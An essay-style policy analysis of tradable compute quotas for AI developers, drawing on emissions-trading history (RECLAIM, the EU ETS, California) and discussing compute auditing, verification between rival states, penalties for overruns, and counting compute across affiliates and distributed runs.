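How long an allowance lasts matters more than when the regulator collects it. In *Market design in cap and trade programs*, Holland and Moore (2013) compared nine programmes and worked out conditions under which the timing of compliance doesn't affect firms' pollution cuts. In *When to Pollute, When to Abate*, a separate study of Los Angeles, they conclude that overlapping compliance dates don't change the outcome, but overlapping permit lifetimes matter a great deal.

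### Borrowing and bad debts

E could instead use three years of quota in the first year and do no development in the next two. It would then get 3 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured at first-year efficiency, instead of 13 × 10^27. A developer in a race might still borrow this way if it thought that being first was worth more than anything it could build later, but a race is when a regulator would least want to allow borrowing.

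The developer may also never repay the debt. It could go bankrupt, but it is more likely to succeed, and then it would have the best model in the country and many customers who wanted the next one. To enforce repayment, the government would have to stop the developer's research for two years. If several licensees had borrowed, they would all lobby for a bigger cap.

A falling cap can make repayment impossible. If each year's quota is a third of the previous year's, all of E's later quotas would total 0.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but E would owe 2 × 10^27.

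Some programmes collect allowances only once every few years, which lets participants borrow from later years in the same period. If a compute regulator collected allowances every three years, E could use all three years' quotas in the first few months. It seems safer to ban borrowing and collect allowances at least once a year.

### RECLAIM, a market with almost no saving

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) has capped emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, from more than 350 power stations and factories around Los Angeles since 1994. Each permit is valid for one year, so sites can't build up a stock. The local air-quality agency issues permits in two overlapping cycles, starting in January and July, which lets a site use some permits from either cycle.

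The agency gave out 40% to 60% more permits than factories needed in the first two years, partly to allow for economic recovery, and planned to shrink the total every year. Permits were plentiful and companies couldn't save them, so prices were low. Permits for the current year cost $26 a ton in 1994, and 1998 permits still cost only $451 a ton. Few companies bought equipment to cut their emissions. By May 1998, companies were installing it at about a fifth of the rate the agency had projected, though the agency's annual reports warned that emissions would catch up with the shrinking supply of permits in 1998 or 1999.

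In the summer of 2000, drought cut the supply of hydroelectricity from the north-western states, and power companies restarted old, dirty boilers in southern California and bought most of the spare permits. Permits for 2000 had traded at an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999. The average rose to more than $45,000, and some sold for $90,000. Power companies could add the cost to their electricity prices, so the high price did little to restrain them. Aluminium makers and others could not pass the cost on, and several factories stopped work because they could earn more by selling their permits. In May 2001 the agency took the power stations out of the market.

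Saving permits might have prevented the price rise. At an interest rate of 10%, a permit that companies expected to sell for $5,000 in 2000 would have been worth about $2,800 in 1994, a hundred times the actual price. Companies would then have had a reason to cut emissions early, and would have had spare permits when the drought came.

EPA disagrees. It argues that companies would have saved their surplus permits from the early years and put off buying equipment for even longer, which could have led to a "fatal failure" of the programme, and to dirtier air when they used the saved permits. EPA's interviews support this, suggesting that many companies didn't plan far ahead and never considered selling spare permits when they decided on equipment. The evaluation suggests that a company worried about future prices could save money instead, or buy permits for future years in advance.

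That advice suits compute, because a licensee can insure itself by agreeing now to buy next year's allowances, which does not increase next year's total. RECLAIM also gives a reason to forbid saving in the first years of a compute cap, when the regulator is most likely to have issued too many allowances. A small, steady yearly cut would be better than several years of loose caps followed by a sudden shortage.

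### Europe's surplus and its reserve

Companies in the EU's carbon market couldn't save allowances beyond the first phase, but they have been able to carry them over since 2008. This stopped the price from collapsing completely, as it had in 2007, but surplus allowances stayed in the system for years.

The recession that began in 2008 cut emissions, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. They entered 2013 with 1.75 billion saved allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). The EU first held back 900 million allowances from its auctions between 2014 and 2016. In 2015 it agreed to create a Market Stability Reserve, which has worked since 2019 by fixed rules:

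- If companies hold more than 1,096 million spare allowances, the reserve takes in 24% of that number over a year, out of the allowances that governments were going to auction.
- If they hold between 833 million and 1,096 million, it takes in everything above 833 million.
- If they hold fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million.
- Since 2023, the EU has cancelled whatever the reserve holds above 400 million.

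At the end of 2025 companies held 1,023 million spare allowances, so governments will auction 190 million fewer over the year from September 2026. Sandbag (2026), a climate think tank, also counts allowances held in reserves and estimates the surplus at 1.7 times the 2025 emissions of covered plants, ships and aircraft, which were 1,139 million tonnes.

The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion carbon allowances from its ETS reserve since 2023. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending cancellation altogether, in response to high energy prices. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that governments and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep it but raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament backed the new threshold in November by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher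 threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

In a market with a fixed cap, a country that closes a coal plant doesn't lower Europe's total emissions, because somebody else uses the plant's allowances. Economists call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place makes another rise. With the reserve, the unused allowances add to the surplus. Over three years of 24% intake, the reserve absorbs 56% of them, and the EU may then cancel them. The economist Grischa Perino therefore argues in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (2018) that the long-term cap now depends on past and future market outcomes, which means nobody can say in advance what it is.

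In an interview with Krätzig (2018) in *Emissions trading*, Perino called the new rules "ludicrously complicated and yet generally ineffective". He preferred a minimum price. He was right that the rules are complicated, but cancelling 3 billion allowances is a substantial effect.

A similar reserve would do little to stop E from saving for a large run, because the European reserve reduces the supply for everybody, not just for the companies that saved. If E had saved 20 lots and the regulator took 24% of all saved allowances out of the next year's supply, each of the five licensees would lose about one lot. E could still use 29 lots instead of 30, and its four competitors would bear most of the cut. A limit on each licensee's savings would restrict E directly.

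### Price floors and ceilings

A government can set a price floor by refusing to sell allowances below a minimum price at auction. If companies don't want them all at that price, fewer reach the market. It can set a ceiling by selling extra allowances when the price reaches a chosen level. Under a soft ceiling the extra supply is limited, and under a hard ceiling the government sells as many as companies want at the ceiling price.

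California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, has a price floor that began at about $10.50 a tonne and rises each year by 5% plus inflation, close to the rate at which prices would rise anyway if firms could save allowances freely. The state also set aside 121.8 million allowances, about 5% of the total for 2013 to 2020, to sell in three equal batches at $40, $45 and $50. In 2017 it added a hard price ceiling for later years. The north-eastern states that jointly cap carbon dioxide from power stations have an auction floor and a similar reserve, and they also lowered their cap after prices fell.

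The EU is adding a soft price ceiling to its second carbon market, which will cover road transport and buildings from 2028. Under a June 2026 deal, it will release 40 million extra allowances, up from 20 million, if the allowance price passes €45, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve* (2026).

Carbon prices often end up at one limit or the other. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2019) estimated where the price in California's carbon market would settle, using only information available before the market opened. A working draft of the study combined 1,000 simulated paths of emissions with 1,000 estimates of how far other policies would reduce them. It estimated a 95% chance that the price would be at or near the floor, and a less than 1% chance that it would fall between the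 floor and the price of the first batch of reserve allowances. In the first 21 auctions, the price averaged 67 cents above the floor, and five auctions failed to sell every allowance.

The loose cap is only part of the explanation. Borenstein and colleagues tried every possible cap and found none that gave even a 10% chance of a price between the floor and the ceiling. Emissions depend mainly on the weather, the economy and rules such as fuel standards. The forecast for 2015 alone spanned 74 million tonnes, from 316 to 390 million, while raising the price from the floor to the ceiling would have cut emissions by only about 35 million tonnes over all eight years. Price changes alone could therefore rarely balance the market. For the programme's extension to 2030, with a tighter cap and more time for companies to respond, the draft gives a 46% chance of a price at the floor, 34% at the ceiling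 and 20% in between.

### Whether compute demand is like this

Demand for compute is at least as hard to forecast as emissions, but it probably responds much more to price because developers want more chips. Even so, the price of compute allowances could easily move outside any range a government chose. The price would depend mostly on what developers could earn from another training run, which a new product or a better algorithm could double within months.

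The price would probably reach the ceiling more often than the floor. California's cap turned out to be looser than companies needed, but a compute cap set at a quarter of past use would bind from the first day, and developers' spending has been growing threefold or more a year. This is a guess, because nobody has yet estimated the demand for compute allowances.

A price floor would still be useful as protection against over-allocation, and it never puts more compute on the market. If the regulator set a minimum price of $20 million per lot and licensees bought only 45 of the 50 lots, it could retire the other five.

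A ceiling is more dangerous because it can force the government to raise the cap. With the values used earlier for trading, each further lot is worth $3 million less to a licensee, so selling one extra lot to each of the five lowers the price by $3 million. If a breakthrough raises the price from $40 million to $90 million and the government has promised a hard ceiling of $60 million, it has to sell ten extra lots to each licensee, or 50 in all, which doubles the cap. If each further lot were worth only $1.5 million less, the government would have to sell 100 extra lots, which would triple the cap. So the more readily developers respond to price, the more extra compute the government must allow to hold the ceiling.

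A price ceiling would release extra allowances when a breakthrough makes training more profitable, and the same breakthrough would probably make training more dangerous. Once the price reaches the ceiling, the cap in effect becomes a tax, which in Weitzman's analysis suits harm that rises slowly. If harm instead jumps once compute passes some threshold, the extra allowances could push compute past it, and cutting the cap the next year wouldn't help.

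The best argument for a price ceiling is political. Borenstein and colleagues note that very high prices don't stop a market from working, but they tend to make governments change the rules, as happened in Los Angeles. A government that refuses any relief may therefore end up abandoning its cap. However, the power stations in Los Angeles had to keep supplying electricity. A developer that can't afford more allowances can postpone a run and keep selling access to its existing models, so the public would have less reason to demand relief.

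California's first reserve suggests a safer compromise, because its allowances came out of the original total. The hypothetical regulator could issue 45 lots and hold back five to sell at a high price. Once those were sold, it should let the price rise.

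## Measuring compute use and penalising overruns

Compute quotas work only if the regulator knows how much compute each licensee has used. A regulator could start now with a register of chips, company logs and outside auditors. Within one country, it would probably catch a company that hid a large training run, but it could miss several percent of a company's compute. Governments that distrust each other would need stronger checks, and engineers are still designing much of the equipment for them.

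### The register and the logs

The regulator first needs a list of chips that shows where they are and who is using them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The Trump administration adopted some similar rules in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to identify their customers and send chips to an outside laboratory, which checks that they are no faster than reported.

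A register that listed only the licensees' own chips would leave out most of the chips they could use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A licensee could rent some of the rest at short notice, so the register has to cover cloud companies too.

The next step is to record what the chips do. Larsen and Dean's November proposal for Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures is the most detailed plan so far. It would require each company to keep a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours, along with other details that depend on the work.

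| Type of work | Who ran it | Other details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, amount of text, whether the text feeds into training, and usually a transcript |
| The company's own use of its models | The access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
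| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, amount of text, the work it was monitoring, and usually a transcript |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, now start many jobs. An auditor who finds a suspicious experiment can use the links to trace which agent launched it and what else that agent did.

The company then converts GPU-hours on different chips into H100-equivalents. In Larsen and Dean's made-up example, one job used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100s per GB200, that is about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours.

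A mistake in the conversion rate can loosen a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work. Suppose a company has 100 H100s and 100 GB200s, and the official table rates a GB200 at only 2 H100s. The company appears to have 300 H100-equivalents, so a 15% cap allows it 45. If it does all its capabilities work on GB200s, it can use 22.5 of them, which are really worth 57 H100-equivalents, or 16% of its true total. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their conversion rates.

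Finally, the company sorts its jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimates how much compute was idle. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers, 4% to misuse monitoring, 4% to other R&D, and 2% to customer work that feeds back into training. The other 7% is idle.

### What the company publishes

Larsen and Dean suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the allocation, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities research, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.

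The random sample is a cheap and fairly strong check. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, the chance of at least one mislabelled project among the 30 would be about 96%. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45%. But someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from a short description written by the company.

Larsen and Dean would begin by adding the report to the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They want to move it quickly to a channel with real liability, such as companies' financial disclosures. Executives who sign false accounts can go to prison, so even honest ones would have a reason to check their staff's figures.

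Present financial disclosures would not be enough to measure compute use. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was just under $10 billion, according to You, but a dollar figure doesn't show what the chips did. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complained in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company's late-October filing did not say how much it paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or include its contracts to buy computing power from them. An auditor would need those contracts to check that every chip Anthropic rents appears in its logs.

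Anthropic's September snapshot of its own compute is perhaps the closest thing to such a report so far. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures from inside the company, with about as much access as its internal risk assessors.

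### What an auditor can check

Lifland points out that an auditor has to confirm both that the logged compute was used as the company says and that no compute is missing from the logs.

An auditor looking for compute missing from a developer's logs can't rely on the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no built-in log that its owner can't alter, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. The auditor has to compare the developer's logs with records kept by others, such as cloud companies' bills, chipmakers' sales records and electricity meter readings.

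Outsiders' estimates provide another check, though a rough one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the compute of five leading developers. Its range for OpenAI runs from about 28% below the central estimate to 26% above it, so such an estimate might reveal that a company had hidden half its chips, but not a twentieth of them.

Larsen and Dean say that their basic version would fail against a company with a strong motive to cheat, and a binding cap would create that motive. They list seven ways to attack it. The two that worry them most are using compute outside the company's books and mislabelling capabilities research, because a company can drift into either without anyone lying outright. So they would require each report to state that the company does neither.

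There may also be too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends rapidly increasing their number and having somebody oversee them. It also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that would show readers what a given audit can and can't establish. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced developers.

### What a 6% error would mean

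Larsen and Dean argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies are trying hard to cheat. When they make this claim, they don't specify whether they mean 6% of all the company's compute or 6% of the part under the cap, and the difference is large. The table assumes a 15% cap, a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute (roughly Anthropic's present rate), and an error entirely in the company's favour.

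| | 6% of all compute | 6% of the capped part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute it could really use on capabilities | 21% | 15.9% |
| Amount over the cap | 40% | 6% |
| Yearly cost of the extra compute | $2.4 billion | $360 million |
| Reported limit that would keep the true share at 15% | 9% | 14.2% |

Every other figure in the disclosure is a share of total compute, so the first reading seems likelier. On that reading, a company could exceed the cap by two-fifths and still pass its audit. A law would have to define the error and probably set the reported limit lower to allow for it.

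A cap with this much error would still slow a company down. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting the capabilities share from 64% to 21% reduces software progress to about 61% of its former pace, compared with 52% at the intended 15%. The larger problem is fairness, because an honest company would know it was progressing more slowly than one that cheated.

The 6% figure is also a calculation about a system less than three weeks old, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any one detail. It would be a mistake to base a law on the figure before auditors have tried to catch a team of insiders paid to fool them.

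### What rival governments would need

A national regulator can search a company's offices and prosecute its staff, but not in another country, where the government might be helping the company to hide its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states' ability to agree at all may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance.

Chip tracking has to come before measuring compute use. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a system for monitoring data centres, concedes that the system fails if a government and its companies can build a data centre that the other side doesn't know about. It leaves that problem aside as more political than technical. Tracking would be easiest at the factory, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification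 of Frontier AI*. Chips made before tracking began, or smuggled since, would be much harder to find.

Inspectors could then visit the data centres they know about. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside the staff, question employees and examine the hardware, much as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

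In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle a dispute over whether they could measure the size of a blast well enough to enforce a limit on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites that experiment as a precedent for cooperation on AI. A compute quota also limits a quantity that both sides have to measure in the same way, so joint tests of measuring equipment would be a sensible place to start.

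Governments could also fit existing data centres with meters that record how much electricity the chips use, and others that record how much data they exchange. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, which serving customers mostly doesn't, so the pattern can suggest which kind of work the chips are doing. The UN board notes that these meters can't show what the chips are calculating.

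*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more ambitious design, in which devices on the network cables copy the AI servers' traffic. A separate set of computers repeats some of the declared work, checks that the results match and releases only a short report in an agreed format, so the host country's secrets stay in the building. Both sides need to trust only analogue components, which they can inspect. The design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring to expose tampering with the digital equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents, might one day replace the repeated work.

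A quota is harder to verify than a pause on all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, distinguishes checks that chips are running only permitted models from checks that training stays below an agreed number of FLOP. The first kind could support a pause, but a quota lets some training continue, so it needs the second kind, which is probably harder to build. Lui worries that researchers are putting too much of their effort into the first kind.

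The table gives a rough idea of how ready each method is.

| Method | What it can show | State at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registers and company logs | Where chips are and what their users say they do | Usable now |
| Auditors and on-site inspectors | Whether records match people, buildings and bills | Usable now, though auditors are scarce |
| Power and network meters | How hard chips work and how much data they exchange | Ordinary meters exist, but ones a rival would trust need more work |
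| Confidential computing, which runs agreed code on private data | The result of a test, without the model or the test questions | Available in recent chips, but a determined state might break it |
| Network taps and repeated work | Whether declared jobs were really run | Still a design |
| Checks built into new chips | Potentially any property of the calculation | Research |

Confidential computing is the most developed of the newer methods. *Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 model in a way outsiders could verify. But researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors that perform a similar function.

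*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that governments might need about a year to retrofit measures that would make hidden training impractical. Developers might then need at least another year to invent training methods that got round them, unless powerful AI was already speeding up their research. Estimates for checks built into chips vary much more. The UN board reports that the most optimistic experts expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

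*Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for limiting the most powerful AI, relies on such hardware. Chips would report their use to an international agency, and the limits its members agreed would be legally binding. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers. They discuss human oversight, mathematical proof and equipment in data centres as complementary approaches, and conclude that all three need more research and testing.

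### Secrets and privacy

Companies have good reason to object, because the logs name their code and datasets, and an auditor who changed jobs could take much of that knowledge to a competitor. Rivals could also learn from the public summary, since a sudden rise in the capabilities share might mean that a large training run had begun.

The usual reply to concerns about confidentiality is that auditors can see everything and publish little. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to the company. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.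 So outside assessors can already work inside a frontier company, but readers have to take much of the result on trust. Compute totals should be easier to publish than research results, since they contain fewer ideas that a rival could copy.

Governments have a similar worry, because a list of data centres and their capacity is useful to an enemy choosing targets. The UN board suggests that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive work.

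The logs would also raise a privacy problem, because they would include transcripts of customers' conversations, except for customers whose contracts forbid the company to store them. Auditors would have to read these private conversations to tell whether a supposed customer was really generating training data for the company. Plan A would give consumers contracts that forbid storage, which protects their privacy but makes that check harder.

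Astral Codex Ten disputes the broader charge that chip regulation amounts to mass surveillance. The rules would apply to chip factories, data centres and their large customers, much as American drug rules apply to makers and sellers of addictive medicines, and nobody would need a licence for a laptop. It guesses that the chip industry would go from averagely regulated to one of the most heavily regulated, and that chips would cost a few percent more. It also notes, correctly, that AI companies already read some users' conversations and discuss reporting them to the police, but that hardly justifies letting more people read them. An auditor could do most of the work from token counts and account records, and open transcripts only for accounts that look suspicious.

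### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose cheating is worth $500 million to a company and the regulator catches 80% of cheats. If the company cares only about expected profit, it will cheat unless

chance of being caught × penalty > value of cheating

so the penalty must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.8 = $625 million. By comparison, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

This calculation assumes that a company keeps its gain even if the regulator catches it. If the regulator can also stop the company from using or selling the model it trained, the company keeps the $500 million only in the 20% of cases where it is not caught. Its expected gain is then $100 million, and a fine of $125 million in the other 80% of cases is enough to cancel it.

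| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $625 million | $125 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion |

Confiscating the model works best when detection is good, and less well if the company has already used the model to make research discoveries, which can't be confiscated.

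Both numbers in the example are invented, and $500 million may be too low. A company that hid 6% of a $40 billion compute budget would be using $2.4 billion of chips, and presumably expects to earn at least that much from them. At an 80% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to deter this. Better detection is usually cheaper than bigger penalties, particularly for a small developer that couldn't pay such a fine. Undercover agents caught Carlos Rafael, and tips and insiders often reveal violations that don't show up in the paperwork, so the law should protect and reward whistleblowers.

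The penalty can take three forms. The simplest is a fixed charge for each lot of 10^26 FLOP over the quota. When licensee A valued an eleventh lot at $60 million, a charge of $75 million would have deterred it at an 80% chance of detection. If a breakthrough raised the value to $90 million, A could exceed its quota openly, pay the charge and still profit. A fixed charge on its own therefore acts as a price ceiling, and the regulator should set it at several times the value of a lot.

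The regulator can also deduct the excess from the next period's quota, as the EPA did with sulphur dioxide. Deducting one lot for each excess lot would let licensees borrow from their future quotas, while deducting two would penalise the overrun. If E used 13 lots against a constant annual quota of 10, it would have only four the next year. A rapidly falling cap limits this penalty, because a licensee whose next quota is 3.3 lots can't give up six.

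Loss of compute is the most powerful penalty. The regulator could suspend a licence and order cloud companies to stop supplying chips. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute would waste about $770 million in a single week without any, before counting lost customers. Hospitals and businesses that rely on the company's models would suffer too, so the regulator would do better to stop development and let the company keep serving customers. Enforcing that would take inspectors in the data centres, since the regulator could no longer rely much on the company's logs. Plan A would create a similar penalty between countries by requiring American and Chinese chips to have the other country's permission to keep running, with cruder switches until the cryptographic version is ready.

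Honest mistakes should be penalised less than concealment, especially while measurements are uncertain by several percent. A licensee that finds an overrun and reports it promptly could face the charge and the deduction. One that hides it could also lose the model, its licence and the executives who signed the report. If the penalties were the same, a company that discovered an overrun in March would have good reason to hide it until December.

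## Split runs, affiliates and distributed training

Auditors can compare a licensee's compute with its quota only if the law says which compute belongs to that licensee. A developer might build a model in stages, have a partner do some of the training, spread the work over many sites or copy a stronger model. The regulator can cover most of these cases by counting all the compute that goes into a model against the quota of whoever commissions the work or controls the result. Copying is the hardest case because it takes far less compute than building the original.

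### Counting a model's whole history

Splitting a run into several does not help a developer get round a yearly quota, but it does help with a ceiling on single runs. Suppose the invented regulator sets that ceiling at 10^27 FLOP. Licensee E trains a model on 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP, then resumes training from the saved copy with the same amount in each of the next two years. E has obeyed both the ceiling and its quota, but its model has had 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP of training. To prevent this, the ceiling has to apply to all the compute used to train the model over its history.

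The European Union has already had to write rules for this kind of sum. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what developers should add up. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and any later work by the developer, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model. Developers count:

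- pre-training and all later training that changes the model
- the compute that generated any private synthetic data, including data they threw away (a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts all 100)
- the training compute of any other models they merge into this one or use as its starting point.

They may leave out publicly available synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments, reward models and the training of a "teacher" model that the new one copies.

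Generating training data can use nearly all of the compute that goes into a model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

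A quota can't use the EU's list unchanged, because the Act uses compute to estimate one model's capability, whereas a quota limits how much development a company does, including failed experiments and reward models. The regulator therefore needs a yearly total for each licensee, which it counts against the licensee's allowances, and a lifetime total for each model, which it checks against the ceiling.

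The EU's margin of error is also too wide for a quota. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which hardly matters for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten. Under a quota, a licensee that reported using ten lots of 10^26 FLOP might have used 13, and at $40 million a lot, the three unreported lots would be worth $120 million.

Merged models are harder to count fairly. If a developer merges ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the total under the Commission's rule is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and his co-authors would by default count only the largest model's compute, because the merged model is not ten times as capable, but they concede that a developer could exploit this by merging one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule seems safer for a quota regime, although it will sometimes overstate what a merged model can do.

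### Where the history stops

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission says few modifications currently reach the cutoff.

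A one-third threshold is too generous for a ceiling on compute. If five companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original's compute, the final model has had 2.5 times as much training as the original, yet no company has crossed the threshold. Much smaller additions can matter too, as they did for o1. So a quota law should pass a model's lifetime total on to whoever modifies it and count every sizeable addition. To spare small companies the record-keeping, the regulator could exempt modifications below, say, 10^23 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a licensee's quota. The exemption would have to cover the sum of all modifications, or each company in a chain could use it in full.

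The regulator also has to choose a starting date for counting training compute. If it counted all past training of older models, anyone who slightly adjusted a model already over the limit would break the law at once. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids this by counting only the further training of older models.

A stricter law could also count the compute of every model that wrote some of a new model's training text, and of the models that wrote those models' training text. Nobody has the records to do this for older models. The Commission leaves out the compute behind public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text, and a quota would probably have to leave it out too.

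### Companies that act for a licensee

A licensee could also train models through a subsidiary, much as Carlos Rafael held his fishing boats through separate companies. Other areas of law have long had tests for when two companies count as one, but these tests are quite different from each other.

| Area of law | When companies count together |
| --- | --- |
| US tax (joint returns) | The parent owns at least 80% of the votes and value |
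| US sanctions | Sanctioned owners together hold at least 50% |
| EU merger control | One company can exercise "decisive influence" over another, through shares, contracts or other means |

If the five licensees set up a joint venture and each took 20%, the tax test would attribute it to none of them. The decisive influence test might not cover it either, unless an owner could veto its main decisions or the owners acted together. If the law used only these two tests, the venture could build models without using any licensee's quota. The sanctions test would cover the venture because it adds the owners' shares together.

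The regulator then has to decide whose quota the venture's compute counts against. If it counted a fifth against each owner's quota, the five could pool their quotas for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same concentration that unrestricted trade would allow. The venture should therefore count as a licensee, with the same holding limit and run ceiling as any other licensee.

Combining the sanctions and merger tests would leave the fewest gaps, but decisive influence is a matter of judgement, and companies would argue about it. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. The two would have to share a quota if the regulator treated them as one developer. Under a 50% ownership test alone, a minority investor could direct a developer's research without counting as its owner. Companies could ask for a ruling before signing a deal, as they do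 with mergers.

Some training arrangements involve companies with no ownership ties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then sells it is the provider, whoever did the training. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. When a customer modifies a model through the developer's own service, an important factor is who controls the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A quota could work similarly. If a cloud partner trained a model for A, the compute would count against A's quota. So would the compute a customer used to modify A's model on A's servers, if A kept the weights. A would then have to charge customers for the quota they used or offer less of the service.

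A partner could also supply AI-generated training data instead of a finished model. The AI Futures Project proposed a ban on buying such data. An auditor would then only have to establish that a company had bought some, not how much compute had produced it. But much of the text on sale now includes some AI writing, and human contractors use chatbots, so a strict ban would also stop many ordinary purchases.

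The regulator could instead let licensees buy the data if they surrender allowances for the compute that generated it. This would work where the supplier keeps good records, and the ban could apply to other suppliers. The exemption for public data also needs a limit, or a licensee could pay a supplier to generate data and publish it. Competitors would get the same data, which makes this less attractive, but the law should still count any data a licensee paid for.

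Customers' conversations need a similar rule. Larsen and Dean's definition of customer work that feeds into training includes text that a company paraphrases before training on it, so rewriting a conversation doesn't change how the compute counts.

### Runs spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines and no central body is in charge.

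If a licensee's logs cover every site it uses, including rented ones, the regulator can count a distributed run against its quota by adding up the compute at each site. Data generation and reinforcement learning are easier to distribute than pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, so the register must also cover smaller sites.

Rented compute needs an extra rule, because a customer can split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough compute to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to "structuring", in which people divide payments to stay below the level that banks must report. American law makes structuring cash deposits a crime in itself. A compute law could likewise ban splitting runs to avoid reporting, and require cloud companies to identify their customers and tell the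 regulator how much compute each one uses. Cloud companies would dislike revealing their customers' identities, and Kryś and colleagues thought in 2025 that work on customer checks was moving too slowly.

Decentralised runs are still very small compared with frontier runs. A run's FLOP count is roughly six times the model's number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. The last column of the table compares each run with Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's data at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

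| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of Grok 4's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 0.005% |

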